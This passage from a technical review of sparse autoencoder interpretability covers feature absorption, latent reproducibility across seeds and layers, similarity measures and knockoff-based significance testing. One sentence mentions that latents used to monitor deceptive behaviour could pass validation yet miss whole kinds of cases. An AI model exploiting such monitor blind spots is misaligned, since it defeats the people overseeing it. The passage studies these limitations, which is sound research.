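Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction. A search for latents that point the same way as the probe would find 6510 and could easily miss 1085.

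### Telling a split from an absorption

An ordinary split can also lower the recall of a single latent. Chanin and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to k latents. They add latents to the probe one at a time and count a new latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

In one SAE at layer 0, the letter "L" has one latent for lowercase words and another for uppercase words. Going from one latent to two raises F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. For "N", a second latent makes almost no difference, so there is no split. The researchers chose an F1 increase of 0.03 as the threshold for a split by inspecting curves of F1 against the number of latents, and they report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. They don't consider the "L" split a problem, since both latents are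 easy to find and either level of detail may suit a given study.

An absorbing latent usually fails this test because it covers too few cases. If a latent with an F1 of 0.81 had perfect precision, its recall would be 68%. Raising F1 by 0.03 would require a second latent that fires on another 4% of all "S" tokens, far more than a latent for one word can cover. A group built by adding latents until the classifier stops improving will therefore include a concept's large fragments but omit its many small ones.

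### Measuring how often it happens

The absorption rate counts these small losses. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents with the split test. They then collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent, and estimate the effect of ablating every other latent there. A token counts as an absorption if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

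- Its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The rate is then

absorption rate = absorptions / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

They set both thresholds by inspection. The similarity threshold mostly saves computation by excluding irrelevant latents. Absorbing latents typically have a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15. They report that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would work equally well for the second threshold.

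They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate rises with width and falls with L0, the number of active latents, so absorption is worst in wide, very sparse dictionaries. Peng and colleagues found that general latents regained their cases at the largest widths, but this does not contradict the trend because Peng and colleagues also raised L0.

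Raising L0 tends to increase latents' recall but lower their precision. The best L0 also differs between letters, and no setting gave latents that matched the linear probe.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out tokens on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2, though absorption may well continue in later layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating anything at the word no longer has an effect.

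*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, adapted the metric to work at every layer and to include partial and shared absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to replace the ablation with the share of the probe direction that a latent contributes to the reconstruction. This measures more cases but does not show whether the model uses those latents. Rates from the original and adapted metrics are not comparable, and there are few outside checks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined SAEBench's general quality metrics but left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault.

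### True of the feature, false of the latent

Gemma represents the first letter of "short" and uses it to answer, but not through latent 6510. The latent's activation on this word is already zero, so ablating it changes nothing. A researcher who tested the latent only on absorbed words would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

How badly a parent latent fails as a test depends on how often the child is present. In the toy example, its recall is 80% when the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases, 50% when the child is present in half, and zero when the child is present in all of them. Chanin and colleagues worry about latents meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour, because a monitor could pass validation and then miss a whole kind of case that the validation set lacked.

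Collecting more data from the same mix will not fix this. Suppose the outcome is whether the parent feature is present. The correlation between the parent latent's firing and the outcome is then 1 without absorption and 0.87 with absorption. A large sample will still give a tiny p-value, which rules out chance but does not show that the latent covers the concept.

Absorption also affects the conditional null, the hypothesis that a latent adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. In the dictionary without absorption, the child latent adds nothing once the parent latent is known, so its conditional null is true. After absorption, the parent latent can be inactive either because the parent feature is absent or because the child latent has fired in its place. Only the child latent distinguishes these cases, so its conditional null is now false. A perfectly accurate test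 would select one latent in the first dictionary and two in the second, although the model and the outcome are the same.

One response is to make the claim about a family of latents instead of a single one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took families such as fruit and its kinds from WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning, and looked for them in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They had planned to score the single best latent on each prompt, but family size dominated those scores, so they measured whole families instead. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations raised the model's scores for the parent category, and subtracting it lowered them, but the child directions had the same median effect. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about the family but gives no reason to attribute the effect to one parent latent.

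Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a different event, in which the children disappear into a shared parent latent. Suppose k children are active at once, each differs from the parent by a component of size α, and every active latent costs λ. Using one latent per child costs λk and leaves no error. Using the parent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper if

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

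With only one active child, no penalty is large enough. The formula therefore doesn't cover "short", where one specific latent replaces the general one.

### Narrower dictionaries and nested ones

Absorption grows with width, but narrower dictionaries have a different fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and a child feature, with the child present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The latent learned mostly the parent's direction, but mixed in about a quarter as much of the child's. They call this hedging, and it occurs because representing both features imperfectly gives a smaller reconstruction error than representing one perfectly. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it. In SAEs for Gemma 2 with up to 65,536 latents, hedging decreased with width but never reached zero.

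Matryoshka SAEs nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used 65,536 latents and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent did not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the letter direction and its error would rise. This protects against absorption only when the general latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048, absorption still lets the SAE use one fewer latent on "short" without increasing the error.

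At layer 12 of Gemma 2, with an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption.

The inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging, in which latents mix in parts of correlated features, because they are narrow SAEs. A parent latent may then fire on all the right inputs but have a less pure direction, so it supports claims about detection better than claims about steering. *Feature Hedging* reports that adjusting the weights of the nested losses improves the balance between hedging and absorption but does not eliminate either.

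In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to improve the general latents by selecting them repeatedly. After each training run, they scored the latents in the smallest dictionary by their estimated influence on the model's next-token prediction. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze its encoder directions, and retrained everything else from scratch. They ran seven cycles, and the last two selections had 197 latents in common.

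SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, although Martin-Linares and Ling plot the reduction without stating its size. Finding the core took seven full training runs, and at the lowest L0 values the latents became much harder to describe in words. Freezing a latent's encoder direction doesn't freeze the threshold at which it fires, so the same core latent can still fire on different cases in two SAEs.

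### Penalizing absorption across inputs

Jin and colleagues attribute absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties being calculated one input at a time. Their method, C2R, adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then takes the L2 norm of each one's activations across the batch. The penalty is the sum of the two norms, multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions.

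The toy model shows why this helps. In 100 inputs, the parent occurs alone 20 times and with the child 5 times:

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost, added up over inputs | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Sum of batch terms | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

The ordinary penalty is lower with absorption, but the batch sum is lower without it. The batch sum is lowest at δ = 1/3, however, so alone it would leave some absorption. Multiplying by the similarity between the two directions adds pressure against absorption, because the similarity is zero when they are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee applies only above a threshold, which 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined exceeded.

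They compared C2R with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, which directly penalizes similar decoder directions. All the SAEs had 100 active latents per input on average. The last column measures how well the model's output survives when it runs on the reconstruction, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Method | Absorption, Gemma 2 | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Output match, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.9621 |
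| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.9597 |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than C2R on both models in Jin and colleagues' own results, although they describe C2R as the best method on absorption. C2R's advantage is that it reduces absorption by about two thirds without a measurable loss in output match. Its lead over OrtSAE on Gemma is within the uncertainty of the runs. C2R adds little training time, but it may wrongly suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. Doubling its strength to reduce absorption further made the output match worse.

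*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training method that disrupts the patterns in which words appear together. This also reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2.

None of these methods eliminates absorption, and the rates are averages over letters, so an individual latent may have a much higher absorption rate than its dictionary's average. First letters are also unusually easy to label. For a concept without a reliable probe, researchers have no comparable way to count the cases a latent has lost.

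## Duplicates across runs and layers, and when two latents are the same

Stitching and persistence experiments compare dictionaries of different widths, so they change the training problem along with the dictionary. A simpler test of whether a latent would turn up again is to retrain with the same width, sparsity and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

### Same data, different seed

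Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latent indices don't correspond across the two SAEs, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents one to one so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

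By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off well above zero.

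Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of whether the description predicts where the latent fires. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.10 to it and fires on characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

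In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how reproducible individual latents are. They picked one SAE as a reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to a plateau of about 8%.

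The gap between 42% and 75% may come from differences in model, layer and width, or from Paulo and Belrose's additional requirement that the encoder directions match. One-to-one matching probably doesn't explain it, because both teams found that taking the nearest latent gives almost the same result.

Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones. Removing them did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Findings about common, influential latents are thus more likely to hold when the seed changes than findings about rare ones.

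Some unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs well. But the region they span is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so this is a much weaker match than one on a concept.

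### Raising agreement between runs

Older SAE designs learn more consistent latents across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an SAE with a penalty on the sum of activations had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. They avoided this trade-off by pooling directions from several runs, removing near-copies, and initializing a new SAE with the directions most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, though the method requires several full training runs.

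Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder makes SAEs learn different features from one training run to the next. The encoder calculates all the activations in one step, and these are often not the best ones for the current dictionary, so training adjusts the dictionary to fit poor activations. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves a small optimization problem for every input. Across four small vision and language models, matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds, and matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and nobody has shown that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

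High agreement between runs can also come from copies within a dictionary. If both runs contain five copies of an easily learned latent, all five have matches and raise the score. Choi and colleagues trained one version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar directions. On Pythia-160M, this version had 3,191 duplicates among 12,288 latents and a decoder agreement of 0.84, while the full method had no duplicates and an agreement of 0.81.

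A latent's reappearance across seeds is evidence of structure that the model has learned. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents largely disappear when the SAEs are trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though automatic descriptions of those SAEs' latents can still score well. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the latents are right, because every run uses the same training objective, which favours absorption and composition. A "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" could reappear under every seed with the same gap.

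### Copies at successive layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 writes there remains at layers 6 and 7 unless something overwrites it. SAEs trained at different layers therefore tend to learn the same feature, and a search through twelve dictionaries could count it as twelve discoveries.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single SAE trained on activations from every layer, so repetition across layers can be seen when the same latent fires at several of them. This happened more in larger models, where activations at neighbouring layers are also more alike.

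With a separate SAE for each layer, researchers have to match duplicate latents themselves. They can compare decoder directions because the layers share a residual stream, but *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) gives two reasons for caution. The model's internal organisation may drift from layer to layer, so that one feature points in different directions, and the comparison ignores the inputs on which the latents fire. A direction that turns by more than 46 degrees between two layers would fail a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 even if the feature hadn't changed. The multi-layer study tried to correct for drift by first translating each layer's activations with a learned transformation, but this didn't obviously increase the number of layers at which latents fired.

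An earlier study reported good matches between adjacent layers using the Gemma Scope SAEs, but a shared random seed probably contributed to those matches. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary note, avoid the matching problem by using one list of latents for several layers. If xₗ is the activation at layer l, then

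f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

In an acausal crosscoder, which reconstructs the same layers it receives, each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer. Its direction can therefore change from one layer to the next without producing a second latent. A causal crosscoder predicts later layers from earlier ones, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes removing duplicates across layers as useful for tracing how a model computes its output.

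Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether crosscoder latents span layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of each of four models. For each latent, they added up the lengths of its eight decoder directions and divided by the longest. This ratio is 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if a single layer has all the weight. It averaged more than 7. They then set one layer's input to zero at a time and recorded how much each latent's activation changed. The same ratio, calculated from those changes, averaged only about 2.

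A typical latent thus contributes to the reconstruction of nearly every layer but depends on input from about two. Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, and their other results support that view, although a feature that persists unchanged could also be detected at any one layer and correctly reconstructed at all eight. On Pythia-410M, crosscoder latents had an average F1 of 0.47 on six classification tasks, compared with 0.65 for ordinary SAEs. A modified crosscoder, which ties the layers' weights together and hides random layers during training, roughly doubled the number of layers a latent depends on for input and reached an F1 of 0.68. Each figure comes from one training run, so it is unknown whether two such crosscoders with different seeds would learn the same latents.

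### Three kinds of similarity

Most of these comparisons use decoder directions, which is only one way to decide whether two latents are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways. Let hⱼ be the activation of latent j on an input, dⱼ its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and E[ ] the average over inputs.

- Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity of dⱼ and dₖ. It uses no data.
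- Activation similarity is E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] × E[hₖ²]). It is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.
- Causal similarity compares effects. The researcher ablates each latent separately, records the change in the model's output as a vector, and calculates the same ratio from those changes.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved with two small constructions that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. In one, the model's activation always points in the direction g, with varying strength z. One latent fires when z is at most 2 and another fires when z is above 2, and both have the decoder direction g. Together they reconstruct the activation exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0.

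In the opposite case, the activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has decoder direction g₁ and the other has g₂, and both have activation z. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

Causal similarity depends on both the latents' activations and their directions. If the output were a linear function of the activation, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. Latents that rarely fire together would then have low causal similarity, whatever their directions. Nearly parallel directions can even have opposite effects. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to v,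 the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Because real models are nonlinear, the formula is approximate and works best for small edits.

The choice of similarity measure made a large difference. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With a threshold of 0.7, pairs of SAEs shared about 1% of their latents by decoder similarity. By activation similarity, the same pairs shared 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals.

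The activation similarity is somewhat inflated because these SAEs have 16 of their 64 latents active at a time, so unrelated latents often fire together. Two independent latents that each fire at a constant strength on a quarter of inputs have an activation similarity of 0.25. Using ordinary correlation, which subtracts this background, lowered the average similarity of matched latents on the family stories from 0.57 to 0.48. The inflation should be smaller in wider dictionaries, where each latent fires rarely.

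### Dividing a latent among its counterparts

A threshold can't describe a split well, because it considers one pair at a time. Suppose a parent latent fires with strength 1 on 100 inputs, and a second dictionary replaces it with child A, which fires on 70 of them, and child B, which fires on the other 30. The energy of a latent is its average squared activation, so the parent's energy divides 70/30. Over these inputs, the activation similarity of the parent and child A is

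0.7 / √(1 × 0.7) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84

For child B it is √0.3 ≈ 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 finds child A but misses child B, even though both are equally faithful parts of the parent.

In general, the similarity is the square root of the child's share of the energy, so a child needs at least 49% of the energy to pass. If the parent splits into three equal children, each has a similarity of 0.58 and none passes. The parent would then appear to be missing from a dictionary that covers it perfectly. Decoder similarity would find all the children here, but only because they have exactly the parent's direction in this idealised example.

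Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a transport plan, which divides each latent's energy among the latents of the other dictionary. It works like a plan for moving sand from one set of piles to another. Latent j in the first dictionary has a share aⱼ of that dictionary's total energy, and latent k in the second has a share bₖ. The plan is a table of amounts Pⱼₖ, in which row j adds up to aⱼ and column k adds up to bₖ. Moving one unit from j to k costs

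cⱼₖ = 2(1 − similarity of j and k)

The chosen plan minimises the total cost plus a penalty with weight ε. The penalty spreads the energy out a little and makes the plan unique. The fraction of latent j assigned to latent k is Pⱼₖ/aⱼ.

In the split example, the plan assigns 70% of the parent to child A and 30% to child B. Absorption gives a similar result. In the toy model of the previous section, the child feature is present in a fifth of the parent's cases. Comparing the dictionary without absorption to the one with it gives these values:

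| Original latent | Latent in the other dictionary | Activation similarity | Fraction assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Parent | 0.89 | 80% |
| Parent | Child, with the parent's direction absorbed | 0.45 | 20% |
| Child | Child, with the parent's direction absorbed | 1.00 | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the parent latent would count as replicated, and the loss of a fifth of its cases would be hidden. The transport plan shows the loss and where the cases went.

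These fractions are exact only when the latents are considered alone and, for absorption, when ε is close to zero. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same energy, and the spreading penalty blurs the result. Comparing an SAE with itself measures this blurring, because an ideal plan would assign each latent entirely to itself. At ε = 0.10, the plans assigned 73–81% of the energy to the same latent in SAEs for GPT-2 and a larger TinyStories model, but only 28–29% in SAEs for Pythia-160M, so fractions for individual Pythia latents at that setting mean little.

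The fractions also depend on the direction of the comparison. Two TinyStories latents from different seeds both fire most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the plan assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that made up only 55% of the second latent's energy.

### Uncertainty from documents and from seeds

Researchers estimate these fractions from a finite sample of text. Tokens from the same document are related, so treating them as independent usually understates the uncertainty. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use a document bootstrap. They draw N documents with replacement from a sample of N, recalculate the energies, similarities and transport plan, and repeat this several hundred times. To get confidence bands that hold for several fractions at once, they take the largest standardised deviation in each repetition and use the 95th percentile of these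 values to set the width of the bands. In simulations with a known answer, the 95% bands covered the true values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time.

The method can fail when the sample lacks rare but influential documents. In another simulation, one document in 200 was of a type that strongly affected the result. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained none of that type, and the bands failed in all 145, because resampling can't produce a kind of document that the sample lacks. Coverage rose to 72% with 256 documents and 92.5% with 1,024. A latent that fires only on an unusual kind of text may need a very large sample, and rare latents are also the ones that tend to differ between seeds.

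The bands treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they leave out variation between seeds. When the researchers compared how well five TinyStories SAEs agreed on two topics, the standard error from seeds was about twice that from documents, and adding documents would not have reduced the error from seeds.

### What a replication claim must specify

A claim that a latent replicates across seeds is incomplete unless it states the similarity measure, the input distribution and the threshold. A complete claim might be that the latent has an activation similarity of at least 0.7 on held-out film reviews with a latent in each of 18 out of 20 SAEs that differ only in their seed.

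The similarity measure should suit the original finding. Activation similarity fits a claim that a latent goes with a label, and causal similarity fits a claim about the effect of ablating it. Decoder similarity is relevant to steering because steering adds the decoder direction. Even papers that use the same measure summarise agreement differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents above 0.7, and the stricter share for which encoder and decoder matches agree. It also ignores the sign of the similarity, so opposite directions can count as a match.

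The inputs affect which latents correspond, even when the SAEs don't change. Suvorikova and colleagues tested 120 transported fractions for a difference between animal and family stories. After a Bonferroni correction, 91 differed in TinyStories-1M, as did 55 to 73 in each of the larger settings. With ten seeds on the three larger models, however, they found no reliable difference between the topics in overall agreement. Average agreement can therefore stay stable while many individual correspondences change.

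A similarity threshold doesn't mean the same thing in every case. Choi and colleagues found five ConSDL latents that each had a decoder similarity above 0.7 to one "beer bottle" latent in an ordinary SAE. The five fire on details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and their similarity to one another is only about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, each of them counts as the same as the beer bottle latent but different from the other four, so the threshold alone can't determine whether there is one feature or five.

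## Testing latents one at a time

When a dictionary has several latents for one concept, marginal tests tend to produce a separate finding for each latent, while conditional tests may produce none. Researchers have applied both kinds of test to SAE latents.

### Synthetic copies as controls

Regressing the outcome on all the latents and checking each coefficient's p-value is an unreliable way to test the conditional null when there are many predictors. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 predictors. A predictor with no effect had a p-value of 0.05 or less in 17–19% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%.

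Their alternative, Model-X knockoffs, controls the FDR without p-values. It gives every latent a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, as a control:

1. Generate the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. They must resemble the latents so closely that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the latents and knockoffs together. For each latent, calculate W, the importance of the latent minus the importance of its knockoff. Importance can be the absolute size of the coefficient in a lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
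3. Find the smallest threshold t above zero that satisfies the "knockoff+" condition below, where q is the target FDR. Select every latent with W ≥ t.

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If a latent's conditional null is true, it is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff, so the sign of its W is random. The number of false selections is therefore about the same as the number of null latents with W ≤ −t. The condition counts every latent in that lower range, null or not, so the fraction tends to overestimate the share of false selections. Candès and colleagues proved that the FDR is at most q for any sample size and any relation between latents and outcome, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the latents.

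Because of the 1 in the numerator, the condition requires at least ten selections at q = 0.1. A study of an outcome that depends on only four latents will therefore usually find nothing, however strong the signal. If a wider dictionary splits those four latents into twelve, the same study can make discoveries.

The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues also describe, has no such minimum. It redraws one latent many times from its distribution given the others, and compares the latent's importance with that of the redrawn versions to get a p-value. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that this is less demanding than making the whole set of latents and knockoffs exchangeable at once. But the test requires refitting the model many times for every latent, which soon takes too much computation.

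### Sentiment in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 labelled film-review sentences was positive or negative. Estimating how the latents vary together takes more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The knockoff+ condition implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less.

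The activation filter doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the tests toward false findings. But it does change the null hypothesis, because each latent's test is now conditional on the other 511 latents the filter kept, not on the whole dictionary. A latent may pass because it correlates with a more informative one that the filter dropped.

Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but an FDR guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies. The knockoffs are partly random and the results come from a single draw, so another draw could select somewhat different latents.

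### The other 75%

Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations. The test does not support this, because a latent can miss the threshold even when its null is false, if the test is too weak to detect its signal.

Enkhbayar counts 383 of the 512 latents as noise, and the signs of W give a rough check on that number. W is positive for 332 latents, and for the other 180 it is not. If null latents divide evenly between positive and negative, there are about 360 of them. This estimate has a standard error of about 19, so its difference from 383 could be chance. But 360 is an upper estimate, since some latents with a weak real signal will also have a negative W.

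A latent can carry information about sentiment even when its conditional null is true. For example, if an informative latent has an exact copy, the null is true of both.

Three other figures in the paper look stronger than they are. Enkhbayar reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.4, which is the average W of the selected latents divided by the average size of W among the rest. Because the method selected those latents for their high W, even pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2 if its top quarter were compared with the rest in the same way.

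Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values of W, down to −0.445, as signs of misleading latents whose knockoffs carry more useful signal than they do. But a knockoff has no information about the label beyond what the latents have, and about half of all null latents should have a negative W by chance.

Finally, Enkhbayar reports a classifier with 77.4% accuracy, but measured it on the same sentences used to train the classifier. According to the figure caption, the classifier uses only the selected latents, but according to the main text, it uses all 512 latents and their knockoffs. With up to 1,024 predictors and 4,096 sentences, some of the accuracy could come from overfitting. Accuracy on new sentences would be better evidence, though it still wouldn't show which latents are null.

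### Normal copies of sparse latents

The FDR guarantee also depends on the quality of the knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a multivariate normal distribution, which is symmetric and almost never produces an exact zero. But SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest W, fires on only 5% of inputs. On the other 95%, its knockoff takes small positive and negative values where the latent is zero, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails.

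Knockoffs drawn from the wrong distribution can push the FDR well above its target. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) describes a simulation with 30 variables drawn from a mixture of three normal distributions, in which some null variables correlate with real ones. With a target FDR of 0.2, knockoffs from the correct mixture gave an FDR of 0.18, while knockoffs from a single normal distribution gave 0.56.

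This simulation was designed to show a failure, and other results are more reassuring. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that knockoffs still control the FDR if the assumed distribution is close enough to the true one. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives three conditions under which knockoffs from a wrong distribution still control the FDR in large samples. Enkhbayar did not check whether SAE latents meet such conditions.

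*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes diagnostics that measure how far a set of knockoffs departs from the swap condition. A more direct check would be to keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a known set of latents, and count the false selections.

### How near-duplicates hide each other

Valid knockoffs still can't separate two latents that carry almost the same information. Suppose latents X₁ and X₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Only the first affects the outcome:

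Y = βX₁ + noise

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of observations. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant. For X₁, the typical values are

marginal z = β√n / σ

conditional z = (β√n / σ) × √(1 − ρ²)

The conditional value is smaller because only the part of X₁ that cannot be predicted from X₂ helps to tell X₁ and X₂ apart, and that part has a variance of 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.99, it is about 0.02, so a marginal z of 10 becomes a conditional z of 1.4, with a p-value of 0.16. A conditional z of 10 would take about 50 times as much data.

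The second latent has no effect of its own, but its marginal z is 9.9. Both latents are therefore significant in marginal tests, but probably neither is in a conditional test. A joint test of whether either latent matters has a chi-squared statistic of about 100 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²). This is very strong evidence that the pair is related to the outcome, but it doesn't show which latent is responsible.

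A correlation of 0.99 is probably rare within a well-trained dictionary. It is more likely when a researcher pools latents from several seeds or neighbouring layers, a natural way to search for a concept.

### One pair can weaken every test

Enkhbayar's method of generating knockoffs spreads the damage from one such pair to the whole study. In a normal construction, a latent with variance 1 has a correlation of 1 − s with its knockoff. The researcher wants s to be as large as possible, because a knockoff that nearly copies its latent is a poor control. The equicorrelated construction, from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), uses the same value for every latent:

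s = 2λ or 1, whichever is smaller

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' correlation matrix. It equals the smallest variance that any weighted sum of the latents can have if the squared weights add up to 1. For the two near-duplicates, the combination (X₁ − X₂)/√2 has a variance of 1 − ρ, so λ can be at most 0.01 and s at most 0.02. This limit applies to all 512 latents even if the other 510 are unrelated to the pair and to one another:

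| Highest correlation between two latents | Conditional z of the real one, if its marginal z is 10 | Largest possible s | Lowest correlation of any latent with its knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

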